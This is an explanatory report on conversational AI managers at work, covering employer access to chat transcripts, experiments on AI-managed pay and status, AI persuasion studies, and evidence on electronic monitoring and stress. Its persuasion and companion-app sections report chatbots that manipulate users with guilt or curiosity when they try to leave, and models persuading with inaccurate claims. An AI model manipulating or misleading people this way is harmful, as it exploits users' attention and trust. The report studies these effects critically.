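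People seem to disclose more in conversation and less when they think an employer might read their answers. Both effects could apply to a workplace agent, because using it feels like talking to a computer but a manager may read the transcript. These studies don't show which effect would be stronger. To test this properly, researchers would give employees the same agent and randomly divide them into three equal groups, telling one that their chats are private, another that their manager sees a summary, and the third that their manager can read everything.

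It is harder to predict how open workers would be with a clone of their manager. One manager in the workshops thought that people would be more open with a clone of someone they know than with a generic agent. Another participant expected workers to feel that someone was listening and would act. That may be true if workers trust the manager, but if they don't, hearing a copy of the manager's voice would remind them to be careful.

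Many workers already wonder whether their employer can see what they tell an AI assistant. In *Can My Boss See This?*, a trainer's account of workshops on Microsoft's Copilot, Heil (2026) reports that participants keep asking the title question. Those who ask will presumably keep their health and their job applications out of the chat, so the employees who reveal most may be those who never thought to ask.

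### Who can read a conversation

A company may keep a worker's conversation with an agent as a full transcript, as a summary, and as part of a count of conversations. Different people may have access to each form, so whether a manager can see the conversation usually depends on which form is meant.

According to Illingworth, Microsoft's compliance software audits every Copilot interaction and copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. OpenAI's logs for workplace customers also capture prompts and responses. Deleting a chat from the screen may therefore leave the employer's copy intact. A line manager would not normally have access to these records, but could ask someone who does.

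As of September 2026, Illingworth knew of no case in which an employer had been shown to have read such chats and disciplined someone for their contents. This is some reassurance, but an employer who found, for example, a job application in a chat would have little reason to disclose it.

Dashboards usually contain less. The dashboard for ChatGPT Enterprise covers adoption and usage, and OpenAI limits it to workspace owners, administrators and people with a special viewing role. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* describes similar restrictions for Claude. A manager learns little about an employee from knowing that she used an assistant 60 times last month, but could still count it against her if they think 60 is too few.

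Smart Reports give more detail than a dashboard but less than a transcript. An administrator can click on a type of work and open the individual sessions, each with a one-paragraph summary, a date and the product used. Names are hidden by default, but an employer can show them, and the system then logs each time someone views them. Anthropic warns customers against using the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions.

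Personal conversations get more protection. They appear only in totals, without names, summaries or a link to the session. The system also refuses questions on certain subjects, which include health, union activity and harassment complaints, according to the Taiwanese news article *Anthropic 推出 Claude 智慧報告 監控員工 AI 使用引發倫理爭議* (何, 2026). These limits are much better than a promise in a staff handbook because the software applies them, but they depend on Claude recognising which conversations are personal. For example, a worker who asks for help wording an email about a "scheduling problem" may not mention that the problem is chemotherapy.

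Removing names from a summary doesn't always keep workers anonymous. If the summary describes a reply to a particular hospital about a late delivery, everyone in the office may know who handles that account.

Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose a company's software reports the number of personal conversations for any team of five or more, a common kind of threshold in staff surveys. Ines works in a team of six, which had 14 personal conversations in October. Her manager then runs the October report for the other five members, who had 5 in total. Both groups are large enough to meet the threshold, but the manager can subtract one total from the other and learn that Ines had 9.

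A report based on a sample of transcripts, as Anthropic's is, would make this subtraction less exact. The software could also block it by not reporting on both groups when they differ by only one or two people, or by adding a little random error to each total. Raising the minimum group size would not be enough, since the same subtraction works with teams of 51 and 50.

Burger King's friendliness figures are for a whole location, but managers may still be able to use them to score individual employees. A small restaurant may have one person taking drive-through orders on a Tuesday night. If managers can see the figures by shift, they can check the rota to see whose score it is. Burger King could prevent this by showing only monthly figures, but managers would then find it harder to use them for the "real-time insights" that the company has promised.

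## Experiments on how people respond to an AI manager

In an experiment, researchers can let software rate people's work and set their pay, whereas Patty and Smart Reports are not meant for evaluating individual workers. Most such experiments test how people react to having an AI manager at all. Few let workers talk to the manager, so the evidence on conversation with AI comes mainly from studies of voters, donors and users of companion apps.

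### A smaller bonus in Minecraft

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a workplace inside Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. They hired 382 people who already played the game. Each worker had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe while the manager's character watched. After each round, the manager rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker received a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents, respectively.

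The researchers randomly gave each worker one of four kinds of manager. Some had a human, chosen from the players who finished the training first. Others had a rule-based AI, which rated workers by how quickly they completed the steps towards the pickaxe. A third group had a decision-tree AI, a program that sorts cases with a series of simple tests, which it learned from crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos. The rest had a human who saw the rule-based AI's recommendation before deciding.

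| Manager | Beginner (0 cents) | Intermediate (20 cents) | Advanced (50 cents) | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
| Workers' ratings of themselves | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents, had managers agreed |

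Human managers gave a 20-cent bonus in 32% of cases and a 50-cent bonus in 46%, for an average of about 29 cents. The rule-based AI gave 20 cents in 88% of cases and 50 cents in 1%, for an average of about 18 cents. It paid roughly 40% less than the humans, even though it rated fewer workers as beginners, because it almost never gave the top rating, which carried the 50-cent bonus.

Workers considered the rule-based AI as fair as the human managers, and their motivation did not measurably fall. Both perceived fairness and motivation dropped under the decision-tree AI.

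Dong and colleagues explain this by how people reacted to ratings they disagreed with. Workers with a human manager felt unfairly treated when the rating was lower than their own assessment of their skill, and very fairly treated when it was higher. These reactions were about half as strong under the rule-based AI. The researchers suggest that a low rating from software feels impersonal and therefore less insulting, although they did not measure emotions directly. The stronger reactions returned when a human delivered ratings with the AI's advice. Motivation lasted where workers continued to feel fairly treated, because those who felt fairly treated in one round tended to be more motivated in the next.

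The decision-tree AI gave nothing to nearly half the workers, though only 8% had called themselves beginners. Its ratings may have been too harsh to seem impartial, or workers may have sensed that its reasoning was odd. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Workers may also have stayed calm under the rule-based AI because its ratings gave them little reason to object. Most workers rated themselves intermediate, and the AI nearly always agreed. It was not detectably more likely than a human manager to rate people below their own assessment. It differed mainly in giving fewer ratings above workers' own assessments, and workers who never saw the human managers' ratings could not know that a human might have rated them higher.

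The pay cut was also small relative to total pay. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, and bonuses over three rounds averaged 87 cents under a human and 54 cents under the rule-based AI, so total pay was only about 4% lower under the AI. The human managers earned a fixed 50 cents a round whatever ratings they gave, so generous ratings cost them nothing. A supervisor with a budget might have been less generous. The effect on motivation is uncertain too, because the likely range for the rule-based AI includes a drop as large as the one under the decision-tree AI.

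The experiment's most important limitation as evidence about conversational agents is that managers and workers could not talk. The game allowed it, but Dong and colleagues turned the feature off to keep the human and AI conditions comparable. Workers couldn't talk to each other either. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a worker asks an AI manager why she got 20 cents. A good answer might have made the lower bonus even easier to accept, or the question might have started an argument.

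### A GPT-3 manager and lower status

Having an AI manager can also lower how much respect people think their job earns them. Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, tested this in five preregistered studies, meaning they published their plans before collecting data. In the first, 229 full-time American workers rated the status their job gave them on a seven-point scale, before and after imagining that an algorithm had replaced their boss. The average rating fell from 5.14 to 4.67.

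Two of the later studies suggest a reason for the lower status. People seem to assume that software can manage only simple work, so they see a job managed by an algorithm as simple. But lower status didn't necessarily put people off. When 202 adults were asked whether they wanted to see job advertisements with a human manager or an algorithmic one, 103 chose the algorithm. Some may have been curious, and the study took place during the pandemic, when many people needed remote work.

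The fifth study used a working AI manager. Another 202 people invented names for a coffee shop, and GPT-3 commented on each person's first attempt, then scored a second one out of 50. Participants believed the best fifth would earn a dollar. The researchers told half of them the manager was a person, and a 20-second delay before each reply made this believable. Because GPT-3 managed both groups, any difference between them came from what people believed about the manager.

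Those who thought they had an AI manager expected the company to see them as having lower status (an average of 3.08, against 3.50 for those who thought they had a human manager), and the gap remained after the task (3.17 against 3.63). Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers, was 0.32 before the task and 0.33 after it (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). With a gap of that size, a random person from the "human manager" group would report higher status than a random person from the "AI manager" group about 59% of the time.

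The "AI manager" group also felt that the company treated them with less politeness and respect (d = 0.43), although the same software wrote the feedback for both groups. They trusted their manager less before the task, but afterwards the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the distrust may fade with experience, but the change in the difference was too uncertain to establish that.

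This study is only slightly closer to a real exchange than the Minecraft study. Participants sent two names and read two replies, and could not object to a score or ask what was wrong with a name. The study also predates ChatGPT's release. People who now use language models for difficult work may no longer assume that software manages only simple jobs, so somebody should repeat the study.

### Helping colleagues and arguing with the bot

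An employer who measured only output could overlook how algorithmic management affects people's willingness to help others. In *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues (2023) report five preregistered studies with 3,153 people, in which those managed by algorithms were less inclined to help others. They attribute this to objectification, or seeing other people more as things than as people.

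*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024) includes an experiment in which researchers paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. Half the workers, chosen at random, were guided and evaluated by an algorithm, and the rest by a person. Afterwards, the researchers asked all of them for advice to help others write slogans. The workers managed by the algorithm gave about 20% less advice, and it was worse, but their own slogans were about as good as the others'.

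In another of their studies, people became less inclined to help when an algorithm took part in evaluating performance, but not when it took part in scheduling. The effect occurred even when a human manager used the algorithm for evaluation. In the team's survey of transport and logistics workers, the effect was weaker among those who regularly spent time with colleagues. Conversational agents could reduce such contact, which might make people even less inclined to help, but this is only a guess because Granulo and colleagues did not test agents of this kind.

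Workers might object more openly if they had someone to object to. In a study published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, Nadine Kathrin Ostern, Jason Thatcher and three colleagues examined ClueBot, a program that Wikipedia introduced in 2010 to remove vandalism. It could undo volunteer editors' changes without asking them. The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss*. After editors complained, the developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created a formal way to challenge its decisions. Its error rate later fell.

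This was a case study with no comparison site where editors had to keep quiet. The editors were also unpaid volunteers who could stop contributing whenever they liked, and Wikipedia needed them. Still, they had a place to compare experiences and a way to reach the people who controlled the software, and the Minecraft workers had neither. A lack of protest in a 40-minute experiment without those channels is weak evidence that workers would accept the same treatment in a workplace that had them.

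### What a conversation adds to a message

We have to turn to politics for evidence on whether an agent can influence people more than a notification can. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of chatting with it. Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than its messages did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. The difference was about 3 to 4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

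Tailoring the argument to the person added only, on average, less than half a point. This is mildly reassuring about assistants that have information about their users, but the models in the experiment were given details like people's age, party and initial opinion. An assistant that has been told Leila's rent is due on Monday has much more useful information for persuading her. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other style of argument. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

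Managers usually care more about what workers do than about what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured behaviour, with 14,779 British adults. A model tried to get participants to sign a real petition with their name and email address, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

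The versions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, adding 16 points. Getting people to form a specific plan for acting added 21, and a mixture of all the strategies added 24. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An agent might likewise get another hour more easily from a driver who was half-inclined to stay than from one who wanted to go home. But signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing, and the experiments had no group that read an ordinary written appeal, so they don't show that an agent would keep Leila on the road longer than a bonus screen does.

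*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four further experiments, in which 6,923 people chatted with language models or human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who could research their topics in advance and earned more if they did well. The debaters changed opinions by 8.3 points, and the models by 4.6 points more. Models also raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

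The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. Their average reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. A spoken agent like Patty can't deliver 300 words in a second, so it would probably lose most of this advantage, while an agent in a chat window could keep it.

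Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. If the same is true at work, an invented reason for Tomas's late shift could be as convincing to him as the real one. But he has a better chance of catching it than a voter has of catching a false claim about national policy, since he can ask a colleague who got the early shift.

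Most of the effect did not last, though a workplace agent can repeat its argument on every shift. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

### Emotional pressure when someone tries to leave

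Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many earn more when people keep chatting. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, said goodbye 200 times to the chatbot in each of six popular apps. In five apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The sixth, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did this, so the behaviour comes from an app's design and is avoidable.

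The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds (d = 1.02) and sent 3.6 messages (d = 1.31). When the chatbot begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds (d = 0.38).

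Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many said so politely, even when the chatbot had pretended to grab their arm.

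When Leila says she is finished for the night, an assistant for drivers could use the same trick by mentioning that something interesting is happening near the stadium. Nobody has shown that Uber's or Lyft's assistants do this. In the experiment, the trick added only about 80 seconds of chat, far less than another 40 minutes of driving. More worryingly, a platform could time a real job offer for those 80 seconds, while she is still looking at the screen.

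### Sympathy from software

Managers also give support, and the evidence on whether AI can do this is mixed. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people read replies about coping with verbal harassment, a familiar problem for workers who answer complaints by phone. They felt more heard after replies from language models than after replies from human experts (5.43 against 4.15 on average, d = 0.82), and more able to cope (d = 1.15). Both effects are large, but the replies did not come from an employer, and none of the participants worked under the software that wrote them.

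People seem to value a message less when they know it comes from AI. *The Empathy Outsource*, in the newsletter 20forty, describes nine studies from 2025 in which more than 6,000 participants rated identical messages as less empathic when they believed AI had produced them. Employees normally know that a workplace agent is software, so the lower rating is probably the more relevant one.

In a survey reported by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025), delivery riders managed by AI rated their management as less kind, warm and caring than riders managed by a mixture of humans and AI did, and trusted it less. When participants in an experiment imagined that they had been in a traffic accident, they became keener to switch to another kind of manager. HKUST's *AI managers may be efficient. Do workers trust them* (2025) describes further studies with more than 1,500 American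 employees, in which the need for an empathetic manager was greatest in situations such as a crisis or personal distress. The article argues that workers are unlikely to believe software cares about them even if it copies human emotion perfectly. This may be too pessimistic, because participants only imagined having an AI manager after an accident, and workers might respond differently to one that immediately found a replacement rider and stopped the late penalties.

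Making an AI agent more humanlike does not reliably improve how workers respond to it. In *When AI gets Personal*, van Zelderen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied employees who worked with humanlike AI agents in a virtual office. Some felt connected or reassured, while others felt frustrated or even worthless. Disappointment could be greater when an agent looked human but did not behave like one. Giving an agent a name and a voice can also trigger people's prejudices. In *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) put teams of three under a human or AI manager presented as male, female or of no stated gender, and found gender bias in how people perceived both kinds of manager. An employer who gives its agent a woman's name may therefore change how workers judge the same decision.

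### Whether these results carry over to work

A participant in a persuasion study can disagree and close the window, and a companion user can delete the app, whereas Tomas needs his wages and the agent may report to the person who sets them. This difference could make an agent at work either more or less influential than the ones in the experiments.

Conversational AI may have more influence at work partly because workers are more likely to give it their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in both of their 2026 papers that it may be hard to get people to talk with a persuasive AI for several minutes unless someone pays them. Employers already pay people for their time and can require them to use the agent. Workers may also worry that ignoring it would look bad.

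Workers may obey an AI manager because they depend on it, even if it hasn't persuaded them. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers described managerial AI whose output everyone presumed to be correct, so they followed it by default, and departing from it had negative consequences. They had also lost some of the human contacts who used to answer their questions and negotiate exceptions with them. If a worker takes an extra shift after chatting with such a system, they might have done the same after a one-line message because they were afraid to refuse.

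Workers, however, have good reasons to be suspicious. Most participants in the political studies had no long relationship with the persuader and little personal stake in the answer. Leila knows that the platform profits when she keeps driving, and she can compare its advice with what she earned last time, feedback that voters rarely get so quickly. If an assistant tells her three Fridays in a row that the airport is busy and she waits an hour each time, she will stop listening to it.

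A check on manipulation is also weaker when people can't leave. In the final experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others. A company that loses customers this way has a reason to stop. Workers who can't afford to quit may show their resentment in ways that are harder to trace to the agent, such as doing only what they must, and their employer may notice only that they work longer hours.

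### The field experiment that is missing

None of these studies randomly assigned real employees to a conversational manager and followed them for months. A large call-centre company could run such a study by randomly assigning teams to four groups that receive the same decisions about shifts and scores in different ways. The first group would get ordinary notifications. The second would hear from an AI agent that gives the true reasons and answers questions in a neutral tone. The third would have the same agent with added warmth and sympathy, and the fourth would hear from a human supervisor. Pay rules and rights of appeal would be the same for everyone.

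The difference between the first two groups would then measure the effect of conversation, and the difference between the neutral and warm agents would measure the effect of displayed emotion. The company would have to assign whole teams, because colleagues who sit together tell each other about their experiences. If it assigned workers individually, it would need about 390 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2). Assigning teams of 20 would roughly double that if teammates resemble each other slightly, bringing the total to about 3,000 workers. Alibaba's trial of suggested replies covered nearly twice as many.

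The experiment should last at least six months so that the novelty can wear off. The researchers would ask workers whether they felt fairly treated, and would count extra shifts, skipped breaks, resignations and offers of help to colleagues. They would also check a random sample of scores by hand in every group, and record how many were wrong and how many of those workers challenged and got corrected.

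Measuring how many wrong scores workers challenge and get corrected would help distinguish a useful agent from a soothing one. Suppose 10% of scores are wrong in every group. If workers with the neutral agent get more of those errors corrected than workers who receive notifications, conversation is helping them. The warm agent's sympathy is costing workers money if they say they feel more fairly treated but challenge fewer wrong scores.

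## What monitoring does to stress, performance and emotional labour

A conversational AI manager would get much of its information from electronic monitoring, which researchers have studied since the 1980s. Their studies cover thousands of people, many of them in real jobs, and give some idea of what an employer should expect from monitoring alone. They can't show what conversation adds.

### Average effects across 70 samples

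*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 63 studies with 70 separate samples. Some studies compared people with and without electronic monitoring, and others asked workers how much they were electronically monitored. The last row of the table covers behaviour such as slacking off, wasting the company's resources or humiliating colleagues, as reported by workers themselves or their coworkers.

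| Outcome | Samples | People | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | about 3,300 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | about 8,200 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | about 9,500 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking | 11 | about 2,800 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no link. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between workers. If half of a workforce were monitored, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link.

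That difference is small for any one person, but it can add up across a workforce. Suppose 20% of unmonitored workers are severely stressed. If monitoring caused the whole difference, and stress followed a bell curve, about 27% of monitored workers would be severely stressed.

Siegel and colleagues found no average gain in the quantity or quality of work, although better performance is usually why employers monitor workers. Monitored workers also broke slightly more rules. They may be retaliating against an employer who seems to distrust them, or employers may install monitoring where people already misbehave.

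Results vary a lot around these averages. For stress, the true correlation seems to vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so monitoring may well go with lower stress in about a quarter of settings. Whether the system gives workers feedback seems to matter. With feedback, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction, compared with −0.02 and −0.10 without it. Performance was not reliably better with feedback either.

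The feedback result is probably the most relevant to conversational agents, because giving feedback is a large part of what they would do. But it came from an exploratory analysis, and workplaces that give automatic feedback may be more stressful for other reasons. Performance targets showed a similar pattern for job satisfaction (−0.25 with targets, −0.08 without), but both figures are very uncertain.

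Laboratory studies found no link between monitoring and stress, while studies in real workplaces found a correlation of 0.16. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect. This is reasonable, as one laboratory experiment had students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But only three of the workplace studies were experiments. The others compared workers or workplaces that could differ in many ways besides monitoring, so they may overestimate the effect.

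Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, so the results apply more to older methods of monitoring than to language models. Newer work doesn't seem to contradict them. A data brief from the California Labor Lab cites studies from 2024 and 2025 that also link monitoring, especially excessive monitoring, with stress and job pressure.

### Pace, anxiety and injury

*Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) draws on a 2024 survey of 1,273 American workers, 69% of whom reported some electronic monitoring. It compares the self-reported health of workers who said their employer monitored their productivity electronically "all the time" with that of workers who said their employer never did.

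| What workers reported | Monitored all the time | Never monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Working faster than is healthy or safe | 46% | 15% |
| Feeling anxious at work all or some of the time | 53% | 41% |
| A work injury in the past year | about 9% | about 4% |
| An injury that needed medical attention | 7% | 2% |
| An injury that needed time off | 5% | under 1% |

The gap in pace is much larger than the gap in anxiety. This fits better with the explanation that monitoring comes with a target and people rush to meet it. If the main problem were the unpleasant feeling of being watched, one might expect the gap in anxiety to be larger. Workers whose tasks a computer always assigned showed almost the same difference in pace (47% against 15% for those who never got tasks this way).

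When workers rush, their target can also rise, as in Amazon's warehouses. In a Reddit post paraphrased in *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a worker wrote that people sacrifice quality and safety to keep up, because employers discipline anyone slower than average. If the standard is the typical worker's speed, about half the staff will always be too slow, however fast they all become.

None of this proves that monitoring injures people. The survey is cross-sectional, meaning that everyone answered it once, at about the same time, so it can't show whether the monitoring or the injuries came first. An employer may well install cameras after a run of accidents, and anxious workers may notice monitoring more.

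The same gap can appear even if monitoring is harmless, as long as employers monitor dangerous jobs more. Suppose 1,000 workers have a fast job in which 10% get injured each year, and another 1,000 have a slower job in which 4% do. Employers monitor 800 of the first group and 200 of the second, and monitoring doesn't affect anyone's safety. Each year, 88 of the 1,000 monitored workers would get injured (80 in the fast job and 8 in the slower one), compared with 52 of the 1,000 unmonitored workers. The gap between these rates, 8.8% and 5.2%, is close to the one in the survey.

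Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for differences between workers and workplaces, and the gap in injuries remained (9.6% against 5.2%). This makes it less likely that such differences explain the gap but doesn't rule it out, because two warehouses of the same size in the same industry can have very different workloads. Also, only 7% of the sample, or about 90 people, reported any injury.

Investigators have also had trouble proving the link at a single company. Washington state's labour agency cited Amazon after finding that its practices, including productivity tracking, forced warehouse and delivery workers to work at unsafe speeds. A judge later cleared Amazon of those citations.

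### What call-centre workers report

In *Making call center jobs better*, Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) report on a survey of about 2,100 call-centre workers, which they conducted in December 2017 with the workers' union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA). In the survey, 77% described their stress as high or very high. About 70% thought their employer used monitoring data mainly for discipline, while around 30% agreed that the data helped them develop their skills.

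Union representatives sent the survey link to members at these employers, and only about 5% responded. Unhappy workers may have been more likely to respond, so the 77% could be too high. The differences between employers are more informative. At the two companies with the least stress, about a third of respondents reported "very high" stress, compared with over 60% at most of the others.

Workers at the least stressed company reported better training, less discipline based on monitoring, and less fear of layoffs. Because these conditions occurred together, it is unclear from the survey how much each one helped. The survey shows that even unionised call centres doing broadly similar work can differ a great deal. High stress was also expensive for employers, since the most stressed workers were absent 10% of the time, compared with 4% for the least stressed.

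A further survey in 2023, which CWA ran with researchers at Cornell and McMaster universities, distinguished between kinds of AI that a question about "AI at work" would lump together. *AI in contact centers* (Doellgast, O'Brady and colleagues, 2023) lists chatbots that replace agents, programs for back-office tasks, and tools for monitoring, coaching and scheduling.

Salaam summarised the results for the US Senate on behalf of the union in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. Nearly 3,000 members took part. Most said automated feedback tools, such as Cogito and CallMiner, made their stress worse, and similar shares said the tools did not make work fairer, easier or more interesting, or improve customer service. Tools for training, and tools that helped agents find information about products and customers, had a positive effect on job satisfaction.

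Salaam gives no percentages, and the union has an interest in limiting monitoring. But the union also reported good news about AI, which it could have left out if it only wanted to complain. The split also fits the field study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which agents who got suggested answers solved more problems and quit less often.

Complaints from union members suggest why live feedback might be worse than no help. Members told the union that the prompts often recommend solutions that break company policy. An agent who follows such a prompt can face discipline for the result, and one who ignores it may get a lower score.

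The newest evidence comes from Britain, where Pannini and Benassi (2026) report in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* that 81% of respondents in telecoms and finance call centres face constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis. Workers described unexplained drops in their scores and feared losing points for their tone or accent. Union representatives said the scores can change variable pay by up to 40%. In the earlier American survey, workers whose variable pay depended on individual performance reported more stress, while those with team-based pay reported less.

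Some of the strain may come from customer service chatbots, which don't monitor workers. *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026) describes a customer who gets no help from a company's chatbot and is extremely frustrated by the time a human answers. If chatbots deal with the easy questions, a higher share of agents' calls will be like this. A survey could then find more stress in call centres that use more AI, even if their monitoring had not changed.

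CWA is also involved in a broader survey by Doellgast and O'Brady that includes telecoms workers in shops, in the field and at home. It could show whether the pattern holds outside call centres, but the union's invitation is titled *Activist Alert! Help Fight AI*, so workers who like their software may be less likely to respond.

### Performing for the detector

Tomas already has to sound patient for his customers. Once software scores his tone, he also has to meet its criteria, which may differ from what a customer wants. A customer in a hurry might prefer a quick, dry answer, while the program gives higher scores for warmth.

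Emotional dissonance is the gap between what people feel and what they have to show. Doellgast and O'Brady's review of call-centre research links it to anxiety, depression and emotional exhaustion. Dissonance tends to be higher where employers combine scripts, heavy workloads and intensive monitoring, because agents have less freedom to handle difficult callers in their own way.

For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers about software that infers emotions. Six knew their employer used it. The other nine were already monitored in other ways and imagined their employer adding it, so their answers show what they feared rather than what had happened to them.

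One of the six, a customer service representative, said that if the software classed her as not "perky enough" on a call, it played a whispered prompt telling her to smile more. She found working under it draining. Another was a teacher whose employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons. She controlled her expression and lowered her voice, partly so that the software would not reveal that she disagreed with an automated lesson plan.

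The teacher's effort did not help her pupils. Roemmich and colleagues argue that workers do this kind of emotional labour to protect their privacy, by preventing their employer from detecting what they feel. It probably works often, since voice models are much better at detecting how a speaker sounds to listeners than how the speaker feels. But the better workers become at it, the less an employer can learn about their well-being from the data.

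More accurate software would not solve the problem. A healthcare aide told the researchers about a pregnant colleague whose employer, relying on the software, said she was not warm enough with patients. The colleague felt forced to reveal her pregnancy to explain her mood. The employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. This is a second-hand account of one case, but the software may have exposed her by reading her mood correctly.

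In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) asked a larger group of 395 American adults to write about the benefits and risks of such software. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves. Others saw possible benefits, such as support for their well-being or less biased decisions, but also had many worries about discrimination and their jobs. Some expected to perform the right emotions, and others said they might refuse or quit.

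The participants were responding to hypothetical uses, and people who say they would quit often stay because they need the income. The survey also deliberately oversampled groups that may face more risk, such as people of colour and people with experience of mental illness, so the 32% is not a national estimate. It does show that the expectation of having to perform extends beyond a few people in customer service.

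A conversational agent could make this better or worse. One interviewee, a social worker considering a hypothetical system, didn't mind an employer asking how she felt if she could choose whether to answer, but she objected to software working it out from her writing or her body. An agent that asks Tomas about a bad call might therefore bother him less than one that analyses his voice. But if the agent records that he declined to answer, or asks again after every call, he will have to sound fine in one more conversation.

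### When monitoring does less harm

What workers believe monitoring is for seems to matter a great deal. In the survey by Hertel-Fernandez, 57% of workers who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring for discipline said they worked too fast, compared with 14% of those who strongly disagreed. The gap was even wider for monitoring that workers thought was meant to stop them from raising problems (67% against 14%). Monitoring they believed was meant to protect their safety or improve their performance was not linked to an unsafe pace or injuries.

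Openness helps too, at least with how workers feel about the system. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that organisations can expect more positive attitudes when their monitoring is more transparent and less invasive. In the British call centres, workers felt less negative about the tools where they could challenge their scores and managers could correct the AI's mistakes. The Indian agents in Partnership on AI's fieldwork who could overrule the software felt more in control.

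Most of this evidence is hard to interpret because it relies on workers' own judgement of what the monitoring was for. Someone with a reasonable workload and a kind supervisor may assume that the software is there to help, while someone who is exhausted may see the same software as a threat. The workload would then explain both their opinion of the monitoring and their stress. Siegel and colleagues hoped to test whether monitoring for workers' own development causes less stress, but too few studies had examined this.

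Some older evidence doesn't depend only on how workers see the purpose of monitoring. Doellgast and O'Brady cite a 1993 study by Nebeker and Tatum, which found more stress where a poor rating led to discipline than where it led to training. The study was one of the three workplace experiments in the meta-analysis.

Monitoring can also improve performance in some jobs. In another of those experiments, airline captains cut their fuel use, especially when they had a specific target to meet. *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) found that call quality was better when employees were assessed more often. An earlier meta-analysis (Backhaus, 2019) found a positive average effect on performance. The later result of about zero is based on a wider search, but an average can hide differences between workers. Captains who can see exactly how much fuel they burned are in a very different position from an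 agent whose empathy score fell for no apparent reason.

This difference might also help explain why feedback looks so harmful in the meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues, while some call-centre research finds the opposite. In a 2002 study by Holman, Chissick and Totterdell, which Doellgast and O'Brady describe, depression was lower where agents knew the criteria and got immediate, positive feedback. A language model can easily give immediate, positive-sounding feedback, but it can explain the criteria only if the employer has set them and lets the model share them with agents.

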